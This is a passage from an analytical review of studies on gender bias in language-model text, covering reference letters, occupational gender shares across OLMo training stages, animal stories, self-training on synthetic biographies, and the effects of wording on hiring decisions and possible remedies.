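The last figure somewhat understates the amplification, because a caption such as "female mechanic" specifies which gender to draw. Among captions without such words, the figure was 2.05. Most of the apparent amplification therefore came from the mismatch between prompts and captions, though a small part remains unexplained.

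The same problem probably affects text. Little on the web resembles a request for a reference letter for a 22-year-old female student, and a count of "warm" across all the training text mixes letters with novels, news and advertisements. A fairer test would compare generated letters with training letters that are about similar people and state their gender in a similar way. Researchers could also give a pretrained model the openings of real training passages and compare the adjectives it produces with those in the original continuations. This is the closest equivalent of using captions as prompts.

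Seshadri and colleagues explain much of the gap between the model and its data, but their explanation doesn't make the images any more balanced. People use ordinary prompts rather than training captions, and when they ask for a picture of an engineer, they get a woman 10% of the time.

### Invented sentences in reference letters

Wan and colleagues looked for amplification within the letters. They used a language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, and checked each sentence of a letter against the biography in the prompt. They counted a sentence as invented if it did not follow from the biography. They then compared the shares of formal, positive and agentic sentences in the invented content with those in the full letter.

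They expected invented content to score higher than the full letter for men and lower for women, and called either result amplification if it was significant. If there was no significant difference, they called it propagation. They found amplification for both models. For example, ChatGPT's invented content was more formal and positive than the full letters for men, and less agentic for women.

However, their tests were one-sided, meaning that they looked for a difference only in the expected direction. A p-value close to 1 in such a test means that the difference went the other way. All six results that did not fit the expectation have p-values of 0.99 or 1.00, which gives this pattern for invented content compared with the full letter:

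| Kind of sentence | ChatGPT, men | ChatGPT, women | Alpaca, men | Alpaca, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | more | more | fewer | fewer |
| Positive | more | more | more | more |
| Agentic | fewer | fewer | fewer | fewer |

In every row, the invented content differs from the full letter in the same direction for men and women. This is probably because a biography supplies achievements, such as winning an award, while the model adds general praise, such as "a joy to work with". That would make the invented part less agentic for everyone.

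The test therefore does not show that invention widens the gap between men and women. Suppose agentic sentences make up 50% of the full letters for men and 46% of those for women. In the invented content, the shares are 42% for men and 38% for women. Both shares are 8 points lower and the gap is still 4 points, but the test would report amplification for women. A better test would compare the gender gap among invented sentences with the gap among sentences that the biography supports.

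Both tests compare the model's sentences with one another rather than with the training text. A larger gap among invented sentences would suggest that the model relies more on gender when it has no facts to work from. But a model that exactly copied the habits of human letter writers could show the same gap, so the result would not distinguish amplification from reflection.

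## Do models reflect, amplify or reshape what they were trained on?

Whether a model reflects, amplifies or reshapes the mix of men and women in its training text depends on the stage of training. A pretrained model mostly follows that mix but somewhat exaggerates its imbalances. Post-training can then make women appear much more often in the model's text, though the order of jobs from most female to most male stays much the same.

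Nearly all of this evidence concerns representation rather than description. None of the studies below compared adjective counts in a model's training text with those in its output, so they can't show whether the link between women and "warm" is stronger in the output.

### OLMo and its training text

OLMo 7B is one of the few language models whose training text is public. In that text, called Dolma, Thaler and colleagues counted gendered words such as "she", "him" and "uncle" in sentences that named one of 220 occupations. Female words outnumbered male words for only 28 occupations. Their share was highest for "homemaker", at 85%.

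They then had three versions of the model write about the same occupations. The base model had only pretraining, the SFT version was also trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and the Instruct version was further trained on preferences. With 23 prompts per occupation, four sampling settings and 50 responses each, the three versions produced more than three million texts.

The stereotype score is the average distance between an occupation's gender split and an even split. An occupation with 75% male words scores 0.25, and so does one with 75% female words.

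| | Stereotype score | Average change in women's share since Dolma, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 0.25 | |
| Base model | 0.35 | −8.5 |
| SFT | 0.21 | +10.5 |
| Instruct | 0.25 | +27.1 |

The base model's output correlated strongly with Dolma but was further from an even split between men and women. Instruct and Dolma both score 0.25, but Dolma does so mainly because men dominate most occupations in its text, and Instruct mainly because women dominate most occupations in its output. Someone who looked only at the scores might conclude that Instruct reflected its training text.

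The results by sector show what happened to the stereotypes. These are approximate shares of women, calculated from the published scores and changes:

| Sector | Dolma | Base model | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning and housekeeping | 52% | 55% | 81% |
| Sciences | 26% | 21% | 78% |
| Architecture and engineering | 19% | 12% | 70% |
| Installation and repair | 23% | 9% | 30% |
| Construction | 13% | 6% | 23% |

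Instruct added women in every sector, but far more in the sciences and engineering than in manual trades. Comparing sectors with odds ratios removes the effect of the general increase. In Dolma, the odds that a cleaning worker is a woman are about 7 times the odds for a construction worker. The ratio is about 19 in the base model and 14 in Instruct, so the contrast is still stronger than in the training text. Between cleaning and engineering, the ratio rises from about 5 in Dolma to 9 in the base model, then falls to 2 in Instruct, which makes this stereotype weaker than in the training text.

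The base model's exaggeration may be smaller than it looks, because Thaler and colleagues measured the training data and the model's output differently. In Dolma, they counted every gendered word in a sentence, so "the engineer thanked his wife" adds one word to each gender's count. In the model's output, they discarded any text that contained words for both genders, which tends to push the shares further from an even split. The prompts also never stated a gender, the same mismatch between prompts and training text that made an image generator appear to amplify its training captions.

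Another problem is that the versions did not all get the same prompts. The base model completed openings such as "On a typical day, the engineer", while SFT and Instruct answered requests such as one to describe a specific person to hire as an engineer. Some of the increase in women could come from the change in prompts. The difference of about 17 points between SFT and Instruct is more reliable, because those two had the same prompts.

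### What the post-training data can explain

Thaler and colleagues also examined the post-training data and found that 39% of the gendered words near occupations in the SFT examples were female. The scores imply that women's average share in Dolma was between 25% and 34%, so the SFT version's average would be between about 36% and 44%. The SFT version may have moved towards its new examples, in which case it would be reflecting a second training text.

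This can't explain Instruct, whose average is more than half. The preference data also leaned male, but the preferred answers were less male (an average imbalance of 12.8%) than the rejected ones (20.4%). Thaler and colleagues suggest that this contrast pushed the model towards women. This is plausible because the method they describe, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a model to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. A model can therefore learn to write "she" more often even if "he" is more common than "she" in the preferred answers, provided that the imbalance is greater in the rejected ones.

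In theory, a small preference can have a large effect. If people prefer one kind of answer over another with odds of *r* to 1, then a model fully trained with DPO changes its own odds as follows:

**New odds = old odds × *r*^(1/β)**

Here β is a setting that limits how far the model may move from its starting point, and 0.1 is a common value. Suppose people choose the answer with a woman in it 55% of the time. The odds are then 1.22 to 1, and raising 1.22 to the power 1/β, which is 10, gives about 7.4. A model that started with 30% women would end with about 76%. Real training usually stops well short of this limit, but the calculation shows that a model can end up with a large majority of women even if its developers didn't aim for one.

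### More women after every stage

Gadhia and colleagues followed a newer model, OLMo 3 7B, through three stages of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. They generated 19,200 short narratives about people in 15 occupations. The prompt stated the character's gender for half of the narratives, and for the other half another model judged whether the character was a man or a woman.

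The odds ratios below divide the odds that a character is a woman after each stage by the same odds in the base model:

| Stage | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.31 | 1.72–3.11 |
| DPO | 2.77 | 1.65–4.65 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.14 | 2.14–4.62 |

An odds ratio of 3.14 would raise the share of women from 50% to 76%, but from 5% to only 14%. Occupations where the character was nearly always a man therefore stayed mostly male. Across all stages, the odds that the character was a woman were about 8 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and less than a hundredth as high for a carpenter as for an artist.

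The intervals overlap so much that the odds may not have risen steadily from one stage to the next. As in the earlier study, the base model had a different prompt, which ended with the opening words of a narrative for it to continue. The three later stages shared a prompt, and the odds rose by a factor of only 1.36 (3.14/2.31) from the first of them to the last. The post-trained versions clearly wrote about women more often than the base model did, but it is less clear how much of this comes from training rather than from the prompt.

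The sampling settings probably also enlarged the differences. Gadhia and colleagues pooled narratives generated at four temperatures between 0.2 and 1, and those generated at lower temperatures featured more women, as one would expect if a woman was already the most likely character for many jobs.

Gadhia and colleagues also searched the SFT data, about 2.1 million examples, for the source of the increase. Female words such as "she" and "mother" outnumbered male ones by 7.7%, an odds ratio of only about 1.08. Mentions of most of the 15 occupations were predominantly male. They conclude that neither finding explains the increase.

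But the totals don't rule out the SFT data as a cause. Most SFT examples don't involve inventing a character, so a few thousand stories with female heroes could teach the model to write about women without noticeably changing the overall count. The audit also didn't cover the pretraining text or the preference data, so it can't explain what DPO added.

One difference between the two OLMo studies is hard to explain. The older base model wrote about women less often than they appeared in its training text, while the OLMo 3 base model already overrepresented women relative to real US workers in nearly all of 84 occupations. The studies used different baselines and different prompts. Gadhia and colleagues asked OLMo 3 for a personal narrative with the missing details filled in, giving name, gender and ethnicity as examples, while the older model only had to continue a sentence.

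### More women in the same order

For models whose training text is private, researchers have used labour statistics and people's beliefs as baselines instead. These comparisons can at least show whether the pattern in OLMo is unusual.

In *From Structured Prompts to Open Narratives* (2025), later published as *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues asked six models to write the opening of a story about a named character in each of 100 occupations, 75 times per occupation. At least 80% of the characters were women in 58 of the occupations, and at least 80% were men in only five. For every model, the median share of men across occupations was below 20%, compared with 47% in US labour statistics and 57% in people's ratings of how male each job seems.

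The order of the occupations was much closer to both baselines. Chen and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare the rankings. Tau is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of occupations and 0 if they agree on only half. Across the six models, tau averaged 0.67 for people's ratings and 0.60 for labour statistics, which means the models ordered about 84% of pairs the same way as the ratings and about 80% the same way as the statistics. Adding women to every occupation doesn't change tau as long as the order stays the same.

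Chen and colleagues conclude that the models follow stereotypes more closely than facts, but the difference is small. The official statistics use broader categories than the rated jobs, so "writer" and "author", for example, share one figure. This makes the official ranking coarser and probably lowers its agreement with the models.

Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with a different task. They gave four models sentences such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" and asked who was late. Either answer is possible, but the models pointed out the ambiguity only 5% of the time. The models were 6.8 times as likely to choose a stereotypically female job when the pronoun was "she" as when it was "he", and 3.4 times as likely to choose a stereotypically male job when it was "he" as when it was "she".

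For "he", the models' choices agreed better with people's ratings (a tau of 0.67) than with labour statistics (0.50). For "she", the two figures were nearly equal, at 0.49 and 0.46. When Kotek and colleagues added names, as in "Mary, the doctor, phoned John, the nurse", the models' choices matched the names rather than the stereotype 97–99% of the time.

Kotek and colleagues also report amplification, because the models matched "she" with stereotypically male jobs less often than the ratings implied. This finding is weaker. Each job always appeared with the same other job, so how often a model chose "doctor" depended on "nurse" being the alternative. The models also gave the same answer in all three repeats 90% of the time, and a model that always picks the likelier answer can make an association look stronger than it is.

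In the sentences with a doctor and a nurse, "she" usually meant the nurse. In the ChatGPT stories that Spillner generated about a day in the life of various workers, 97% of the doctors were women. The same model could produce both results. A sentence with two jobs mainly tests which one the model associates more with women, and that can still be the nurse even if nearly every doctor in its stories is a woman. A story about a doctor alone tests how often the model makes the doctor a woman.

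### Which jobs changed

The female majority was not spread evenly across Spillner's 66 professions. The stories had only women for 28 of the 33 stereotypically female professions. Hairdressers, nannies and florists were therefore more female in the stories than in people's ratings.

The results varied among the stereotypically male professions. Carpenters, butchers, bartenders and computer programmers were even more heavily male than in the ratings. Bankers, chefs, pilots and professors were split almost evenly between men and women. For doctors, dentists, lawyers, astronauts and research scientists, at most a fifth of the characters were men.

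Many of the jobs in this last group have high status, while many that stayed male are manual. The results for OLMo 7B Instruct are similar, with large increases in the sciences and engineering and small ones in construction and repair. Chance is unlikely to explain the same pattern in two unrelated models.

Spillner suggests that the people who rated ChatGPT's answers corrected the best-known stereotypes, such as the male doctor, and that the training then overcorrected. Fewer raters may have thought of female carpenters or male nannies. This explanation fits the pattern, but Spillner could not test it because OpenAI's data are private. The short stories in ChatGPT's training text might also contain many female doctors, in which case the same result would reflect that part of the text.

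Whatever the cause, the change went mostly one way. Women moved into men's jobs in the stories, but men hardly moved into women's.

### Why animal characters are different

Finkley and colleagues found feminine characters in only 2.2% of the 23,800 stories that six models wrote about talking animals. One of the six, OLMo 3 7B Instruct, is from the same family as the model that wrote about so many female workers, yet only 3.2% of its animals were feminine.

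For a human baseline, Finkley and colleagues used an earlier survey in which 1,327 people completed nearly the same sentence about an animal that goes to a river. They report that people were six times as likely as the models to write a feminine character (13.4% against 2.2%). But the models' figure also includes stories involving farms, kitchens and stores. In the river stories alone, 2.8% of the models' characters were feminine, so people were nearly five times as likely to write one.

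Part of the gap comes from models avoiding gender altogether. These figures separate the two effects:

| | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of gendered characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (river only) | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |
| OLMo 3 | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |

OLMo 3 rarely gave the animal a gender, but when it did, its split between male and female was close to people's. GPT-5.1 gave the animal a gender more often than people did, and nearly always made it male. Avoiding gender therefore explains most of OLMo 3's shortage of female animals, but none of GPT-5.1's. The survey's respondents were readers of a data-journalism site, so their habits may differ from those of the people who wrote the models' training text.

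Several differences between the tasks, starting with the prompts, could explain why one produces mostly women and the other almost none. A story about an accountant has to include a person, and Chen and colleagues also required a full name, which usually indicates the character's gender. A story about a bear can use "the bear" or "it" for three sentences without giving the animal a gender.

A model may overrepresent women in many occupations because it keeps giving its main characters the same female name. In the 15 stories that Raffini and colleagues read closely, Gemini always named its heroine Elara. Talking animals in a three-sentence story seldom need a name, so this habit would not affect them.

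Post-training is another likely reason, because gender bias in occupations is a well-known problem that developers have probably tried to correct. Finkley and colleagues chose animals partly because they expected developers to have overlooked them. If developers did overlook them, the animal stories are closer to what the models learned in pretraining. English-language children's books would supply many male animals. Finkley and colleagues cite research showing that female human characters became more common in these books during the twentieth century, while female animals did not.

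This explanation doesn't cover why GPT-5.1 made its animals male much more often than GPT-4o did, even though the same company trained both. Women also don't outnumber men in every text about human workers, since men had 66% of the roles in the scripts and other media that Kazemi and colleagues generated. The genre a prompt calls for may determine which part of the training text a model draws on, but these studies can't confirm this because they did not vary genre and occupation together.

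### Word by word

A model might learn the gender balance of each word separately, or it might learn a general preference for one gender and apply it to every word. In the second case, the count of an adjective such as "warm" in the training text would predict little about its use in the output.

Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, tested this with systems that translate English speech into Spanish, French and Italian. In these languages, words that describe the speaker often have a masculine and a feminine form. For example, an Italian translation of "I have become a student" must use "diventato" if the speaker is a man and "diventata" if the speaker is a woman. The systems had learned from a single public dataset, so the researchers could count both forms of each such word in it. On average, the masculine form made up about 70% of the uses.

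With the more accurate of two kinds of system, 86–92% of the feminine forms in the output were the rarer form of that word in the training data. Conti and colleagues conclude that the system did not simply copy each word's own balance. But the percentage is high partly because the masculine form was more common for most of the words, so a feminine form was nearly always the rarer one. A better test is to ask whether the system chose the feminine form more often for words that are usually feminine in the training data. Their published counts give the answer:

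| Language | Feminine outputs for words usually feminine in training | Feminine outputs for words usually masculine in training |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 52% (24 of 46) | 44% (173 of 394) |
| French | 58% (22 of 38) | 41% (130 of 317) |
| Italian | 48% (12 of 25) | 42% (140 of 332) |

A word's own history in the training data made a fairly small difference, which supports the researchers' conclusion better than their headline figure does. However, the system's input included the speaker's voice. It chose the correct form for 77–81% of the feminine words and 91–94% of the masculine ones, so the voice overrode much of what it had learned about individual words. A text-only model lacks that signal and might rely much more on word frequencies.

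The researchers also removed the sound and measured which form the rest of the system preferred. Its average preference for the masculine form was 74–81%, depending on the language, compared with 68–71% in the training data. The second kind of system, trained on the same data, had an average preference of 63–64%. The first design therefore amplified the general imbalance in the data, while the second weakened it. Neither system had learned to work without sound, so these figures may not show exactly what each had learned about the language, but they are still a reason not to expect the same effect in all models.

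This is the closest any of these studies comes to tracing single words from training text to output. But "diventata" only marks the speaker as a woman and does not describe her the way "warm" or "brilliant" would.

### What post-training does to descriptions

The other half of Gadhia and colleagues' narratives, in which the prompt stated the gender, does concern description. The researchers measured sentiment, regard (the social standing a text gives a person) and how much the content varied among ten narratives written from the same prompt.

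Each figure below is the average for women minus the average for men, in standard deviations, calculated from the published regression results:

| Measure | Base model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of content | +0.23 | −0.50 | −0.44 | −0.49 |
| Sentiment | +0.04 | +0.51 | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| Regard | +0.20 | +0.25 | +0.49 | +0.37 |

The base model's narratives about women were more varied than its narratives about men. After post-training, the narratives about men became much more varied while those about women barely changed, so the narratives about men ended up more varied. This looks more like reshaping than amplification, because the gap reversed instead of growing.

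Sentiment and regard fell for both genders during post-training, but sentiment fell less for women, which opened a gap in their favour. For regard, the change in the gap between genders was significant only after DPO. The prompt asked for the person's challenges, and a post-trained model is more likely to follow that instruction and write about hardship, so the general fall does not necessarily mean that the model had become harsher.

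These gender gaps are small compared with the effect of the job. Regard differed by 2.15 standard deviations between teachers and mechanics. A university degree raised it by about 0.54 standard deviations, more than the gender gap at any stage.

The lower variety for women appeared only when the prompt stated the gender. When the model chose the gender itself, post-training increased variety at least as much in narratives about women as in those about men. Perhaps the word "female" in a request leads the model to write about womanhood, or about one kind of determined heroine, while "male" changes little. This is a guess, because the study measured how varied the vocabulary was but not which words the narratives used.

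These measures also don't show which adjectives changed, and ten narratives could be very similar without being stereotyped. The study shows that post-training changed how the model described women and men. But it has no matching measures for the training text, so it can't show whether the base model had first reflected or amplified the descriptions it learned from.

### Training on a model's own text

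Chatbots now write some of the text on the web, and new models learn from it. Any exaggeration could therefore build up, as it did in Taori and Hashimoto's simulation with photographs.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested this on biographies. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. They then had the model write new biographies, trained it on those, and repeated the cycle for five rounds. In one version, each new biography began with the first 30 tokens of a human one. In the other, they gave the model three human biographies as examples, and it wrote its own from the beginning.

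After each round, the model was given real biographies and had to pick each person's profession from two similar options, such as nurse and physician. The gap score below is based on the difference in the model's performance between men's and women's biographies in the same profession, so 0 means no difference. MMLU is a general knowledge test with four options per question, so random guessing scores about 25%.

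| Round | Gap, human openings | MMLU, human openings | Gap, three examples | MMLU, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 13.9 | 26.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before a model's general abilities visibly decline. The first round supports this, especially with human openings, where the gap grew and the MMLU score hardly changed. The later rounds are less clear. With human openings, the gap was larger after the fifth round than after the first, but the MMLU score had fallen by ten points. With three examples, the gap returned almost to its starting size, while the MMLU score fell to the level of guessing. A model that can no longer tell professions apart may make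 its mistakes more evenly, so a smaller gap at that point is not an improvement.

The researchers also point out that perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, kept improving, but they measured it on each round's own training text. A model can easily predict text that it wrote itself, so this improvement is weak evidence of quality.

Human-written biographies also increased the gap, raising the score from 10.3 before any training on biographies to 13.2. The first round of synthetic text then raised it by about the same amount. Other tests gave mixed results. On one benchmark of social bias, the score doubled over five rounds with human openings. On CrowS-Pairs, which compares stereotyped sentences with less stereotyped ones, the preference for gender stereotypes rose in the first round and then fell below its starting point.

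The experiment used a very small model that trained only on biographies it had written itself between rounds. Real training data mixes synthetic text with much human writing, which would slow any such build-up.

They also include text from post-trained models, which this experiment left out. ChatGPT's stories, with their female doctors and male carpenters, can end up in the pretraining text of later models. A base model trained on those stories could reflect its training text accurately and still repeat a pattern that an earlier model's post-training created.

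## When is a difference in wording a harm, and what reduces it?

A difference in wording can harm a person by depriving them of something, such as a job, or harm a group by portraying it in a demeaning or narrow way. Experiments show that the wording of a reference letter can affect whom readers choose, but they used letters in a human style and compared praise for ability with praise for hard work, not agentic words with communal ones. It is therefore still uncertain whether chatbots' wording keeps anyone from getting a job.

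### Two kinds of harm

Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, use the terms allocational and representational harm. A system causes allocational harm if it unfairly distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, between groups. It causes representational harm if it shows a group in a less favourable light, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. A stereotype can therefore be a harm even if nobody loses a job because of it.

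Blodgett and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many did not explain what the harm was. No ethical motivation was apparent in 32%, and 16% gave only vague reasons or none. Thirty papers mentioned allocational harms as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Some papers justified work on stereotypes by citing effects on résumé screening that they had not measured. Blodgett and colleagues argue that researchers should say which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why.

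The same adjective can help one person and hurt another. "Warm" might count against an applicant for a research post and in favour of an applicant for a nursing post, though the odds ratio would be the same. Wan and colleagues warn that biased letters could sabotage women's applications, but they measured only the letters and relied on earlier studies of letters written by people for the effect on applicants.

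### Letters that people wrote

Trix and Psenka (2003), in *Exploring the color of glass*, analysed 312 letters for successful applicants to faculty posts at a large American medical school. The letters for women were slightly shorter on average (227 words against 253), and they differed in other ways:

| Feature of the letter | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks a basic element, such as any detail of the applicant's record | 15% | 6% |
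| Contains something that raises doubt | 24% | 12% |
| Mentions an "accomplishment" or "achievement" | 3% | 13% |
| Gives the applicant a title other than "Dr" | 3% | 12% |

Doubt raisers include hedges, faint praise and irrelevant remarks. One example is "She worked hard on projects that she accepted", which a word count would probably treat as praise.

The school had hired everyone in the sample, so the study can't show whether weaker letters kept anyone from being hired. The percentages also don't take the applicants' records into account, and more of the men may have had titles for the letters to mention.

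Madera, Hebl and Martin (2009), in *Gender and Letters of Recommendation for Academia*, also tested how readers responded. They first analysed 624 letters for 194 applicants to junior posts in a psychology department. Letters for women had more communal adjectives and letters for men had more agentic ones, even after adjusting for publications, honours, teaching and other parts of the applicants' records. Six psychology professors then read the letters, with names removed and gendered pronouns replaced by "he/she", and rated how hireable the applicants seemed.

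Letters with more communal words received lower ratings, with a standardised coefficient of −0.28. Neither agentic words (0.09) nor the applicant's gender (0.04) was significantly associated with the ratings. In a further analysis, letters for women had more communal words (0.28), and letters with more communal words received lower ratings (−0.26). Multiplying these two coefficients gives women an indirect disadvantage of about 0.07, or a gap in ratings of roughly 0.15 standard deviations between the average woman and the average man.

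The professors rated real letters that differed in many ways, so communal words may have appeared in letters that made a weak case without causing the low ratings. The communal score also counted both adjectives such as "kind" and a broad set of words about other people, including "children", "family" and "colleagues". A letter about someone who studies child development could score as highly communal whatever it said about the applicant's character.

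The study also fits the chatbot letters poorly. The clearest gender difference in those letters was in agentic sentences, but Madera and colleagues found no significant link between agentic words and hireability. Wan and colleagues cite the study as evidence that men have a higher residency match rate, but it covered psychology jobs and did not measure match rates.

A later, larger study, *Novel Measures Reveal Subtle Gender Bias in Academic Job Recommendations* (Bernstein, Macy and colleagues, 2021), examined 2,206 recommendation letters for jobs in particle physics and social science. By the standard word lists, the letters did not describe men as more agentic or women as more communal in either field, though male physicists wrote more about effort when recommending women.

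The researchers then searched for single words that differed by gender. Two of them kept only the words relevant to hiring, without knowing whether each was more common in letters for men or for women. Nine of the eleven remaining words in physics were more common in letters for men, and twelve of the sixteen in social science were more common in letters for women. Contrary to the stereotype, "brilliant" appeared in 8.6% of physics letters for women and 3.4% of those for men. A search like this finds some differences by chance, so the individual words are weaker evidence than the overall pattern.

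### Experiments on readers

To show that wording affects a decision, researchers have to change the wording and keep the candidate the same. Hochleitner, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *How Tinted Are Your Glasses?*, did this in two experiments. In the first, 514 academic economists read about a candidate called Julia or Thomas and chose which of three summary paragraphs would be most likely to make them offer an interview. The paragraphs differed in only three sentences, which stressed ability ("bright and creative") in one paragraph, hard work in another and neither in the third.

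In the second experiment, 959 graduates chose among three candidates of the same gender who had different letters. The graduates earned more if the candidate they chose did well on a quiz.

| Readers and candidate | Ability | Hard work | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, woman | 60.8% | 20.9% | 18.3% |
| Economists, man | 56.2% | 25.9% | 17.9% |
| Graduates, woman | 60.7% | 28.0% | 11.3% |
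| Graduates, man | 54.5% | 31.5% | 14.0% |

Readers clearly preferred praise for ability, whatever the candidate's gender. A model that praised men for ability and women for effort would therefore put women at a disadvantage. The size of that disadvantage is less clear, because readers had to pick one letter even if they liked all three. When the economists rated the letters separately, the median likelihood of an invitation was 9 out of 10 for each letter.

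Other participants in both experiments chose a letter on the candidate's behalf, and overall they chose similarly for men and women. But those who held stereotyped views, or who did not know the research on gender in academia, were 14–15 percentage points less likely to choose the ability letter for a woman. The rest tended to choose it more often for women. Recruiters generally favoured women, which offset some of the effect of weaker letters. In a March 2025 version of the paper, Hochleitner and colleagues estimated a net hiring gap of about 5% against women when the letter writer held stereotyped views or did not know the research.

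People have also rated chatbots' texts, including the bedtime stories and persuasive messages, on qualities such as warmth and directness. The ratings show that readers can notice some differences on average, but the raters did not decide whom to hire, so the studies don't show that anyone loses an opportunity as a result.

### When the reader is a model

Some employers now use language models to screen applicants, and a model may respond to gender differently from a human recruiter. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models résumés that were identical except for a male or female name. The models rated the women as more qualified and were up to three times as likely to hire them, but recommended lower pay. Some models offered women about 89 cents for every dollar they offered men.

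Which gender a model favours can also depend on the job. In *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025), models choosing between an equally qualified man and woman tended to favour men for construction jobs and women for personal care jobs. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs Applied to Recruitment* (2026) found that agentic wording in a job advert lowered models' scores for female candidates but not for male ones. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an earlier test in which seven of ten models were significantly biased against men in at least one industry.

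These studies varied the candidate's name or gender, or the advert, and not the adjectives in a reference letter, but they are still a reason not to infer an outcome from a letter's odds ratio. If the screening model favoured women, a woman whose letter had fewer agentic words might still get the job and then receive a lower salary offer.

### Is an 8% difference a harm?

Some differences in wording may be accurate. Madera and colleagues acknowledge that the men and women in their sample may really have differed in the traits their referees described. This defence is weaker for matched prompts, which give identical facts about the man and the woman.

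A difference may also be what the user wants. If a parent asks for a story for a daughter who loves horses, the story should probably have horses in it. Muthukumarana and colleagues propose that when a request mentions no interests or preferences, changing the child's gender should not systematically restrict the abilities, activities or roles in the stories. A parent might mention a daughter to get a story suited to girls, but a model can infer little from the word "daughter" alone about what this girl enjoys.

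A more serious objection is that the difference is small. Agentic words were about 8% more frequent in the bedtime stories for sons. At the measured rates, a son who heard a 150-word story every night for a year would hear about 1,910 agentic words, and a daughter would hear about 1,760. This difference has not been shown to lead to harmful outcomes, and Muthukumarana and colleagues say that their results do not establish psychological harm to children.

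Madera and colleagues point out that small disadvantages can add up, citing a computer simulation. This argument is stronger for careers than for bedtime stories, because missing one promotion can rule out the next.

Whether the difference is a harm under the principle about children's stories depends on what produces the averages. If every story for a daughter had slightly fewer agentic words, she would still hear about the same activities and roles. But if there were two kinds of story, an adventurous one with six agentic words and a gentle one with three, the measured averages would mean that 74% of the stories for sons were adventurous, compared with 61% for daughters. That would be a restriction worth correcting. The word counts fit both possibilities, so researchers would have to sort the stories by plot to find out which is true.

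### Changing the prompt, the text or the training data

For a reference letter, the simplest remedy is to leave gender out of the request. The user can ask for a letter about "the candidate" and add the name and pronouns afterwards. The model then has no gender to respond to, unless other facts, such as attendance at a women's college, reveal it. This remedy is less useful for stories, because the model still has to choose the characters' genders.

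A user can instead state the gender and tell the model to describe men and women alike. Researchers can test such an instruction by generating letters with and without it and comparing the log-odds ratios, but they need a lot of text. If the instruction reduced the agentic odds ratio from 1.18, as in Wan and colleagues' smaller set of letters, to 1.05, detecting the change at the 5% level would take about 1,100 agentic words per gender both with and without the instruction. Showing that 1.18 differs from 1 takes a quarter as many per gender.

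An editor rewriting the finished text has to change more than its gendered words. When researchers neutralised such words in persuasive arguments, the pattern of a model's ratings hardly changed. The editor would also have to change which qualities the text emphasises and, in a reference letter, check that the new praise is true. Calling a woman "a natural leader" to match a man's letter could make her letter less accurate.

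Developers can also change the training data. Finkley and colleagues describe gender-tuning, which alters gendered words, for example by changing "women in the kitchen" to "men in the kitchen". But using similar numbers of male and female words does not guarantee balanced output. Female words were only slightly more common than male ones in OLMo 3's fine-tuning examples, yet the fine-tuned model wrote about women much more often than the base model did. Most users can't retrain a commercial model, and Wan and colleagues point out that existing methods for controlling a model's output may not work on closed systems such as ChatGPT.

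### Changing a model's internal activity

With an open model, researchers can try to change the gender information inside the network. Muthukumarana and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.2 3B, whose internal activity revealed the listener's gender almost perfectly. They tested three of the 28 successive blocks in which the model processes text.

They generated stories for 96 combinations of country and narrator. For some of the stories, they replaced one block's output at the prompt's last token with the output from the matching prompt for the other gender. As a control, they made random changes of the same size.

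Without any intervention, the stories for sons had 4.8 more agentic words and 9.0 fewer communal words per 1,000 than those for daughters. If the replaced activity determined the wording, the swap should have reversed these gaps. The measured shifts below are relative to the random changes:

| Prompt and inserted activity | Kind of word | Shift if the gap reversed | Measured shifts at the three blocks |
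|---|---|---|---|
| Son's prompt, daughter's activity | Agentic | −4.8 | +0.6, −1.0, −0.3 |
| Son's prompt, daughter's activity | Communal | +9.0 | −0.9, −0.2, −0.5 |
| Daughter's prompt, son's activity | Agentic | +4.8 | +0.2, −0.1, −0.7 |
| Daughter's prompt, son's activity | Communal | −9.0 | +1.4, −0.1, +1.1 |

None of the twelve shifts was significant. For communal words, the 95% confidence intervals rule out a shift in the expected direction of more than about a fifth of the gap, so the failure is not just due to too few stories.

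A likely reason is that the swap changed only one position in the prompt, so the model could still use the activity at earlier positions, including the word that stated the child's gender. Even when information can be read at one point in a network, the network may not rely on that point when it writes. Changing several positions or blocks at once might have a larger effect, but this experiment did not test that.

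### What equal word counts can hide

A remedy can equalise a score in an undesirable way. Developers who aim for the same ratio of agentic to communal words in stories for sons and daughters could achieve it by removing kindness from the daughters' stories. They should therefore check the rates of agentic and communal words separately.

Totals for men and women can also be equal even when some words are used more for women and others more for men. Bernstein and colleagues give the example of letters that call women "creative" more often but "innovative" less often.

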